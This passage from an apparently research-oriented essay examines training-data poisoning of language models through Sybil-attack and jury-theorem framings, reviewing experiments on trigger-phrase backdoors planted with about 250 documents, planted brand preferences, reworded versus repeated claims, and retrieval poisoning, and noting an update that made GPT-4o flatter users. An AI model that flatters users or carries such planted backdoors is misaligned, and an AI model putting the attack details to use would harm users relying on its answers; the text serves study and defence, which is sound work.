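Goldman contrasts this with Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's philosophical model of consensus, in which each person whose opinion has any value moves the result toward that opinion, so every clone of a leader moves it further toward the leader's. Training has the same weakness, because each document that survives filtering adds to the total.

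In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady says he thinks Goldman's principle is too strong. He accepts that going by how many people hold an opinion is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, recounts his example of a weather forecaster whose predictions other people repeat. These followers may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people choose to rely on this forecaster, that is a reason to trust the forecast.

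Some numbers help here. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the other half are guessing, so that one picked at random is right 70% of the time. A neighbour who has watched them for years repeats a good forecaster's predictions 90% of the time and a poor one's 30% of the time. The forecast alone multiplies the odds by 7/3. The forecast together with the neighbour's agreement multiplies them by

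$$\frac{0.5(0.9)(0.9)+0.5(0.5)(0.3)}{0.5(0.1)(0.9)+0.5(0.5)(0.3)}=4.$$

So Coady is right that the follower adds something. But Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because the neighbour prefers good forecasters and therefore repeats true forecasts more often than false ones. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the listener already knows how good the original source is. If she does, she learns nothing new from the neighbour's choice.

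As more neighbours agree, each judging the forecaster separately, the figure rises towards 9 but never exceeds it, because 9 is the figure for a single forecast from someone known to be a good forecaster. With independent forecasters the figure has no such limit, and three of them are enough to bring it to 12.7.

Jennifer Lackey raises a different objection, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give another, which Chad copied from Beth. Lackey argues that how much Chad's agreement counts depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement counts for something. If he copied without thinking, it counts for nothing, but Lackey attributes that to his irrationality and sees no need for a general rule against dependent opinions.

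Barnett answers with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. An onlooker should still think the two answers about equally likely, since the millions are in effect reporting one result. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already heard.

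That test suits web text well. Someone who knows that a group of sites always runs the same stories can predict the rest after reading one of them. The test also catches a case that a search for common owners would miss, in which a thousand unconnected site owners publish the same chatbot's answer to the same question. These owners are like the people watching the strut.

None of the replies to Goldman gives a reason to count a blind copy as further support for a claim. The followers in Coady's example have assessed their forecaster, so they are not copying blindly, and Lackey agrees that a parroted opinion adds no support. Someone who owns 500 sites and posts the same unchecked claim on all of them therefore adds no support by repeating it.

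### Condorcet and the independence of sources

The classic argument for trusting large numbers has the same requirement. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the two conditions of his theorem. Each voter must have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

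If independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. If the eleven are one voter and ten copies, the majority is right 70% of the time. If the copies belong to somebody who wants the wrong answer to win, they also violate the competence condition, and adding more of them makes the majority less reliable.

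Independence fails easily even among honest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who have never met can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 25% of the time on the tenth, because a misleading document about it has circulated. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of a very large crowd will be right on the nine and wrong on the tenth, so adding voters can never raise its accuracy above 90%.

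Philosophers have tried to repair the theorem by requiring independence only once the shared influences are known. In the example, voters can be independent among the straightforward questions and among the misleading ones, but they are usually wrong about the misleading ones, so the competence condition fails there. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions. Those causes are mostly invisible in a corpus, because a text seldom shows where its author got a claim.

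Goldman argued that people working in the same field very often share an influence, even if they don't influence each other directly. He was replying to the philosopher John Pollock, who had suggested assuming that sources are independent until there is some sign that they aren't. The case for that assumption is even weaker on the web, where so many pages are copies.

Statistical independence alone doesn't guarantee that agreement is more reliable either. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) challenges Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more independent experts is more likely to be correct. The proof assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a truth. If they are instead equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses. Whether independence makes agreement more reliable therefore also depends on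 how the experts reason.

Wright thinks independence is valuable because it exposes a claim to more kinds of criticism. Ten identical experts who work alone are more like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Proving that 500 sites in a training corpus have 500 owners would therefore rule out one kind of dependence, but it would not show whether any of those owners had looked into the claim.

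### Where the comparison breaks down

If a backdoor attacker picks a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, $n$ in the formula above is zero and the planted documents have all the votes. The number of planted documents needed seems to stay at about 250, perhaps because the model needs enough examples to learn the pattern but there is no honest text for them to outweigh. The attacker doesn't particularly need many identities either, so limiting each person to one website would have little effect if that site could publish 250 different pages.

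The Sybil model also fits poorly when owners hide nothing. A newspaper group may run 200 local titles, each with a registered publisher and a named editor. A state broadcaster may publish openly in 30 languages. In Douceur's terms, each is one entity with many identities, but nobody has faked anything, and every outlet would pass a check of its documents. Goldman's test at least addresses the right question for deciding how many votes the newspaper group should have, which is whether a given title would have dropped the story had it been false. A title whose own reporters check local news adds something on local news, but if it prints a national page supplied by head office, it is a copy on national news, so no single count of identities will be right for both subjects.

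Honest sources copy as well. Newspapers reprint agency reports, bloggers quote newspapers, and students paraphrase Wikipedia. In the file-sharing network, it was normal for a node to give the same answer as its neighbours, and only common control made agreement suspicious. In a corpus, ordinary borrowing produces much the same pattern as an attack, which makes attackers hard to identify. This may not matter for weighing a claim, since a blind copy adds no evidence whatever the copier's motives. A developer could discount dependent documents without accusing anyone. But some of those copiers will have been Coady's good judges of forecasters, and the discount would discard the information in their choices.

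An attacker who takes over a trusted page adds no new identity, and the frequency argument suggests that one altered document should have little effect on a subject that many others cover. The effect could be larger if developers repeat their best documents in training, as the Allen Institute does, because the developer would then duplicate an altered page that scored well, and the attacker would need no additional identities.

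Finally, an attacker in the file vote either wins or loses, whereas in training each planted document makes the attacker's answer slightly more probable. An attacker might be content with changing one answer in ten, and even slight contamination means that frequency matching alone can't guarantee the right answer every time.

### Where accounts really do vote

In some parts of training, people do cast votes through accounts, and there the Sybil model applies almost without translation.

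The best-known example is WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which was released in 2019. WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, counting upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI relied on these votes to judge quality because it could not review millions of pages by hand.

A score of three is a very low barrier to Sybil attacks, since one person with three accounts could supply it. To stop such an attack, honest Reddit users would have had to notice the post and vote it down, and most posts attract little attention. The threshold also did not rise with the number of users, so a larger honest crowd gave no automatic protection. But the votes decided only whether a page entered the corpus, where it was one document among millions. The attacker would still have needed to get enough pages in to affect the model.

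Votes have also determined the order of text inside a corpus. Meta took 2% of the training data for LLaMA, its 2023 model, from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. According to vgel.me, this material was sorted by score. A rigged vote has less power here than it did in the Reddit filter, because it can move an answer up a page but doesn't decide whether the page is included.

User ratings are a more direct route. Many chatbots let people mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and developers can use these ratings in fine-tuning to make similar answers more or less likely. Here the identity is an account, the vote is a rating, and the tally is whatever rule the developer uses to combine the ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used by millions of people, that had made it flatter its users. OpenAI later named a new training signal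 based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. Those ratings were presumably honest, but people like to hear that they are right, and a shared taste for flattery is a common cause of error that breaks the independence Condorcet's theorem assumes.

By Margolin and Levine's reasoning, a dishonest campaign would be worthwhile only if its goal were worth more than the cost of the accounts it needed. The developer has some control over both the cost of an account and the number required. It can require a phone number or a paid subscription, limit how much any one account counts, and ignore accounts that rate only a single topic. It can also see when each account was opened and what else the account has done. Someone filtering a crawl can do none of this, because they have only a web address and some text.

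Developers also hire people to write and judge example answers. One concern, raised on vgel.me, is that an attacker could bribe these workers, who are often badly paid. Each bribed worker is a real person with a single account, so a check for fake identities wouldn't catch them. Comparing several workers' ratings of the same answer could expose the bribed ones, as long as the attacker hasn't bribed most of the group.

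## Training experiments: how much planted text changes a model

Crawled text has no accounts to count, so researchers measure an attacker's influence by experiment. They train one model on a corpus with planted text mixed in and compare it with another trained only on clean text.

The results bear on what an attacker would need. If influence depends on the share of the corpus, the attacker has to plant more text as corpora grow. If it depends on the number of planted documents, a larger corpus gives no protection. And if a claim gains weight from appearing under many names, or under trusted ones, the attacker has to collect identities, as in a Sybil attack.

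### 250 documents at every size

Early experiments fixed the attacker's share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters with planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million planted tokens, and it isn't possible to tell from the results whether the share or the number was responsible. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker, because 0.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix would be almost six billion tokens.

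Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by holding the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every setting three times, producing 72 models.

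Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would have a simple backdoor, writing normally until the trigger appeared and producing gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that could come next at each point in a text. They found that a rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

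With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough to create the backdoor. At the standard corpus size, the 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the planted share was about 20 times smaller.

Gibberish might have been a special case, so Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the share of planted samples from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of planted samples, the models had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

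They also inserted planted text about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the size of the training updates held equal, poisoning the model took about the same amount of planted text each time, even though by the last point it had trained on about four times as much clean text as at the first. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that got a model to comply with harmful requests.

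However, the figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of spreading the documents. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of planted samples, the language switch needed about four batches of 1,024, or some 4,100 samples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. Reducing the planted share from 0.1% to 0.0005% (2,500 documents) lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level.

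A backdoor also has to survive fine-tuning to affect users of the finished chatbot, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived when planted text made up only 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, but a backdoor meant to defeat safety training did not survive even at 0.1%. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive fine-tuning. More pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor.

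### Why clean documents don't outvote a trigger

In the file vote, a million honest nodes would outvote 250 fake ones. But if a trigger appears only in the planted documents, the clean documents don't affect what the model learns about it, however many there are.

The total penalty that training minimizes has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{no trigger}} + L_{\text{after trigger}}.$$

All the clean documents are in the first term, and only planted documents contribute to the second, because nobody else uses the trigger phrase. Adding a billion clean documents therefore makes the first term larger without changing the second. A model that can recognize the trigger phrase can keep both terms low by producing gibberish when the phrase appears and writing sensibly when it doesn't.

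The attacker also had every vote with 100 documents, but the backdoor failed. Frequency matching describes where training would end up if it went on long enough, and a model needs a certain number of updates to get there. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of successive updates that contain planted text. That would explain why packing more planted samples into each batch made each sample less effective. On this account, 250 documents were enough because they supplied enough of these updates, not because they formed a majority.

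Training on clean text helped the attacker in one way, by making a backdoor planted early harder to find by accident. After a burst of heavy poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

### When the share matters

An attacker with a cruder aim, making the whole model worse, does have to compete with the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They then compared how well each pair predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed

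$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity.

A standard argument gives $a=2$. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the penalty, where the penalty is nearly flat, so a shift of size $\varepsilon$ raises it by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Halving the corrupted text would then cut the damage to a quarter. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues proved that the standard smooth setting can't generally produce such exponents, but that a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information can. For one setting of that model, the exponent is 0.67 if data are limited and 1.5 if data are plentiful, so halving the corrupted share removes 37% of the damage in the first case and 65% in the second.

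The newer training runs don't distinguish the effect of the share of planted texts from that of their number any better than the older experiments did, because each comparison used a fixed total amount of text, so the share and the number changed together. The theory is the better reason to think in shares, since good and bad text influence the same predictions.

A false claim about a public subject falls between the two cases. Under frequency matching, it competes only with honest documents on the same question, but their number tends to grow with the corpus. If one document in a million covers the subject honestly, a corpus of 10 million documents has ten honest ones, and 250 planted documents would give the false claim 96% of the probability. The final Olmo 3 mix has 3.15 billion documents, so it would have 3,150 honest ones, and the same 250 would give the claim about 7%. If frequency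 matching holds, a larger corpus should dilute a false claim about a well-covered subject, though it does not dilute a backdoor.

### Planting a preference between brands

Graf and colleagues tested claims about topics that honest web pages also cover. They tried to make models favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the attacker's choice. They planted 40 of these in the training text and kept 20 for testing. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the planted preference or to the same sentence with the names swapped.

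A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, the rate rose to 71.5%.

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on data containing planted text at three rates. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text and, at the same rate, more planted tokens. The table gives the shift in points before fine-tuning, with the approximate number of planted tokens in brackets.

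| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1 million) | 19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

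The share of planted text is constant down each column, but the shift nearly quadruples in the left-hand one, so the share alone does not seem to decide the outcome. In the right-hand column, the shift stays near 20 points at every size even though the number of planted tokens grows twentyfold. The effect there could have reached its ceiling.

Pure frequency matching predicts a flat line in every column. If planted text makes up a fraction $r$ of a corpus of $D$ tokens, and honest text on the subject a fraction $h$, the attacker's share is

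$$\frac{rD}{rD+hD}=\frac{r}{r+h},$$

and the size of the corpus cancels out. The left-hand column doesn't fit that. One possible reason is that 26,000 tokens, or roughly 500 short statements, were too few for the smallest model to learn from, much as 100 documents were too few for the gibberish backdoor.

Comparing cells diagonally instead holds the number of planted tokens roughly constant. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on around 270,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the share differed tenfold. This suggests that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share. A second pair supports this less clearly, since about 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points and 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2. The models in each pair also differ about tenfold in size, and if larger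 models learn more from each example, that could hide the effect of dilution. Separating the effects of model size and dilution would require training models of one size on corpora of different lengths, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The largest model's remaining shifts at the three rates were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so a hundredfold increase in planted text made no visible difference. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, shifts that small may be mostly noise. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without question and answer labels, which is closer to a normal comment. It moved the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 after.

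Zhang and colleagues had found a more persistent effect. They planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors, such as California being larger than Texas, at a combined 0.1% of the corpus. The bias remained after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If divided evenly, the planted text came to about a million tokens per claim, far less than the 52 million that Graf and colleagues used for a single pair of companies in their largest model. The two teams fine-tuned on different data, which may explain the disagreement, but neither tested this.

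### When the truth is outnumbered

In both of those experiments, nobody knows how many honest documents the planted text competed with. Krestnikov knew the number in his experiment because he generated the whole corpus of contradictory mathematics problems. When the corpus had one wrong solution for each correct one, his model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability if the wrong ones contained random errors, but no advantage if the wrong ones followed a consistent false rule.

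He then used two or four random errors for every correct solution, so that correct solutions were in the minority. The test covered a wider set of problems, so the figure for one error per correct solution is a little lower than 59.0%.

| Random errors per correct solution | Correct solution's share if the model only matched frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
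| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct solution's share fell as the number of different errors grew, but it stayed above what would be expected from frequency alone. Some of that margin came from differences in length between the solutions. On problems where all the solutions were equally long, the margins were 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. In the last row, the four errors together had at most 64%, or 16% each on average, so the correct solution was still the most likely single answer.

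When the errors in the training data all followed one false rule, models tended to prefer whichever solution was more common. Krestnikov tested this in small models with 3.5 million parameters by varying how often the false rule appeared and checking which solution the model found more probable. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. These figures are shares of comparisons, not the probability the models gave the false solution. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 60% in the first case, and so would prefer it in every comparison. The real models were noisier than that.

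He also tried this with real prose, replacing names consistently across 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mixture of true and altered text, models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases, which suggests that they learned the consistent falsehoods about as easily as the truth.

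An error doesn't have to be the same every time to have an effect. In another test, a digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the correct result, a pattern that a model can learn. With models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 55% to 57% against random errors and 43% to 45% against errors chosen by this pattern. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still beat the particular error in the corpus by about 65 to 35, so the lower share doesn't mean the models had come to favor the falsehood. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the models had moved toward the false system or had just become less certain of the right answer.

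His earlier draft made bolder claims, and he has withdrawn three of them. One was that models resist a false system more strongly the more complicated it is. The evidence for it came from the pairwise comparisons that flatter a model when there are several possible errors. He also no longer thinks that consistent errors do better than the truth at equal frequency, because the false solutions were simply shorter. And he dropped the claim that models of every size prefer the truth. (The smallest models are hard to judge anyway. Even when he trained one on a corpus with no errors, it assigned only 64% to the correct solution, because probability leaked to answers it had never seen.)

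The surviving results suggest that coordinated errors affect a model more than scattered ones, but the number of names behind the errors was not a variable in any of Krestnikov's experiments.

### Does it matter who published it?

Models are usually pretrained on text without its source, so 1,000 pages give the same training text whether they come from one website or 1,000, provided they all pass the filters. Extra domains then help an attacker only by getting text into the corpus.

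Planted text could have a different effect if it shows where it came from. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which source to believe in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They gave famous people random aliases. A typical training document paired a tag with a definition, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, while those with the other never did. Both tags were strings of random characters, so the model could learn their reliability only from the data.

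In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew as the tags predicted accuracy better.

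This is a basic form of reputation, with the usual weaknesses. When the tags were good but imperfect guides to the truth, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. An attacker who takes over a respected site would benefit from that. In one test, the model absorbed definitions with a tag it had never seen before more readily than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they trained on everything together. If it holds more widely, an attacker could escape a bad reputation by opening a new site.

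More recent work has put real web addresses in front of pretraining documents, mainly to make training more efficient. The model reads something like "en.wikipedia.org" and then the article. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality didn't speed up training in those experiments. It is less clear how much of the address is needed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the full address worked better than any part of it, whereas in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) the domain name alone did about as well.

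The experiment with scrambled addresses in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* is the most relevant to fake identities. It replaced each address with a meaningless string, always the same one for the same address. The average test score was 56.7 with both real and scrambled addresses. The benefit therefore came from knowing which documents belonged together, and the model didn't need to recognize a famous name.

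Grouping pages by address helps someone with 500 domains, because it puts one owner's pages into 500 groups. In Douceur's terms, the address labels an identity rather than the entity behind it. A label for the owner would be more useful, but a crawl doesn't contain one.

Many sites also publish too little for a model to learn much about them. In the corpus used for that experiment, only 2% of addresses had more than 100 documents each, and these supplied 65.1% of the documents. A new domain with 60 pages would have a record as short as those of millions of small, honest sites.

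These experiments measured how quickly models learned in general, not whether a model trained with addresses favours the better source when two sources disagree. Source labels are therefore a promising but untested defence.

### Repeating a claim or rewording it

Filters that remove near-duplicates push an attacker to write many versions of a claim, which may not weaken the attack much. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared rewording with repetition by teaching models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C.

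The researchers trained some models on the same statement, repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what people normally believe. They then asked the models new questions and marked the answers both leniently, giving credit for stating the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion. For example, if the question was whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, an answer that only repeated the melting rule would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one.

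Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. Much more repetition did not consistently improve performance on questions that required applying the fact, and the resulting models could recite the claim but often couldn't use it.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model 20 facts in a row and tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact had been repeated in the same words and 46% when every fact had been reworded. In a follow-up experiment, how a fact was taught made no clear difference to whether it survived training on ten later ones. Varying the wording of the later facts did the least damage to what the model had already learned. An attacker controls the wording of the planted claim but not the rest of the corpus, so they can't create the conditions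 that produced the 46%.

These experiments all used fine-tuning, which focuses on one fact at a time. In pretraining, a planted page is one among billions. Even so, the result casts some doubt on experiments that repeat a few texts many times. Graf and colleagues planted 40 statements of about 50 tokens each for a given pair of companies. To fill 0.1% of the largest corpus, each statement had to appear roughly 26,000 times. A campaign with thousands of different statements might have had a stronger or more lasting effect, and it would have been harder to filter out.

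### From small models to contested facts

The largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times that size, and 250 poisoned documents would make up only 0.000007% of it. Their result held from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens with no sign of weakening, so it is reasonable to expect it to hold somewhat further, but this is an extrapolation and applies to backdoors as simple as making a model output gibberish. Scale might help or hinder an attacker depending on the goal, since less of the effect on brand preferences survived fine-tuning in larger models.

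A frontier model also goes through more training stages than these models did. Developers repeat their best documents in the training mix, but none of the experiments repeated planted pages in this way. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned only on chat and safety examples. A longer programme might erase a planted preference, or it might leave it intact because none of the examples mention Citroen.

The experiments are even further from testing a contested fact, such as who shot down an airliner. They involved brand preferences, which are partly a matter of taste, and arithmetic, which a model can check by doing it. On the airliner question, a corpus might contain thousands of news reports, official findings, arguments in several languages, and articles that repeat a false account in order to refute it. Whether those refutations move a model toward the true account or the false one depends on how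 well it connects the claim with the correction, and none of these experiments included refutations.

A direct test would start with a real disputed question and a count of the honest documents that address it. Using models of a single size, researchers could vary the number of honest documents while holding the planted text fixed, then do the reverse. To test the Sybil comparison itself, they could train models with each page's web address attached, putting the same planted pages under one domain in one run and under a thousand in another. If the model trained on the thousand domains repeated the planted claim more often, the attacker's fake names would be adding influence beyond that of the text.

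## Tests of whether models and filters discount copies

If a model or filter could recognise that 500 pages repeated one claim from one origin, and count them once, an attacker would gain almost nothing by opening more sites, and nobody would need to know who owned them. Researchers have tested how well chat models and text filters do this, and older work on databases and shared training tried to build it in.

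### The same table twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The people, buildings, products and sources were all invented, so the models couldn't rely on anything learned in training. Each model had to choose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how much its probabilities changed when they added a source to each table.

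When each side had one table, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to social media users and private individuals. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A text can claim any of these attributes without proof. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the text authenticates that origin.

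Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways.

| Social media side of the prompt | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, credited to two users | 33.9 |
| Same table twice, credited to one user | 30.0 |
| One table, credited to both users | 6.2 |

In the first two versions, every model switched to the social media answer. In the third, the models stayed with the government.

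A model that counted distinct sources would have responded about equally to the first and third versions, which name the same two users, and not at all to the second, in which one person says the same thing twice. Instead, a second copy of the table made a difference of about 30 points, and a second name made a difference of roughly 4 to 6. Two names in one table's heading may be easy for a model to overlook, but that can't explain why the first two versions had such similar effects. The models seem to give much more weight to repeated text than to distinct sources. An attacker facing such a model would hardly need fake identities, since one account that repeats itself does nearly as well as two.

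Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the preference for government sources. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to give the same probabilities when one table appeared twice as the original gave without repetition. They used newspapers and private individuals as the sources in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing.

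Combining this with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came in the test of a government table against a repeated table with no source, where the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In the test against social media users, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

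But the model learned to ignore a second identical table. It had no training examples showing when a second source deserves extra weight, and after training it also distinguished less between two users with a table each and two users sharing one. If the second user had checked the claim herself, her agreement should have counted.

How much it should count depends on how closely the sources' errors are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case. If $k$ sources make normally distributed errors of the same size, and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

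$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. Perfect copies have $\rho=1$, so any number of them is worth one. With $\rho=0.2$, ten sources are worth about 3.6 and 500 are worth about five. Most tests of language models use exact repeats, for which counting once is correct. With partly dependent reports, counting once throws evidence away, and an instruction meant to stop a model from double counting can make it discount too much.

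Some models do respond to the variety of sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used language models to judge claims in news reports, and two of them responded to the number of different outlets as well as to repetition. They still couldn't reliably tell whether the reports gave independent evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models were somewhat sensitive to dependence between sources. A second name added little in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but that may not hold for every model or every kind of prompt. Where outlet names do carry weight, an attacker can make a claim more persuasive by inventing outlets.

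### Choosing the better source

Schuster and colleagues' models answered without reasoning through the question first. Reasoning seems to help a model choose a good source over a bad one. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models two documents that contradicted each other on a figure, such as an agency's budget. One might be written like an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article and the other like a Reddit post, each with a matching web address. They prompted the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

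With that pairing, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's figure on 27.7% of 600 questions. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, failed on 1.5%. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, failed on 40.7%. All the models could identify the more reliable kinds of source when asked directly, but their answers didn't always reflect this.

Performance was worse on real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and added a contradictory detail to each pair, such as the colour of a person's shirt. GPT-4o failed in 28.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.0%, although many of Gemini's failures were refusals to pick an answer. In one refusal, Gemini correctly described Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still answered that it didn't know.

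Another part of the test removed the good source. The models received one unreliable document that answered the question and were told to abstain if they lacked reliable information. o3, which had done so well with two documents, repeated the unreliable claim at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still repeated the claim in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the kind of document. So a model can be good at ranking sources and still repeat a false claim when it has no other source to compare.

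The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The test also never includes more than two relevant documents, so it can't show whether o3 would still have followed the encyclopedia if five Reddit posts had agreed with one another.

### Six copies or six versions

Lee and Kim (2026) tested larger groups in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up passages and bases its answer on them. For each of 500 questions, Lee and Kim gave the open model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages: six that supported a false answer chosen by the attacker, two that supported the correct answer, and two fillers. The six passages supporting the false answer were either nearly identical or worded differently.

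| Model's answer | Six identical passages | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

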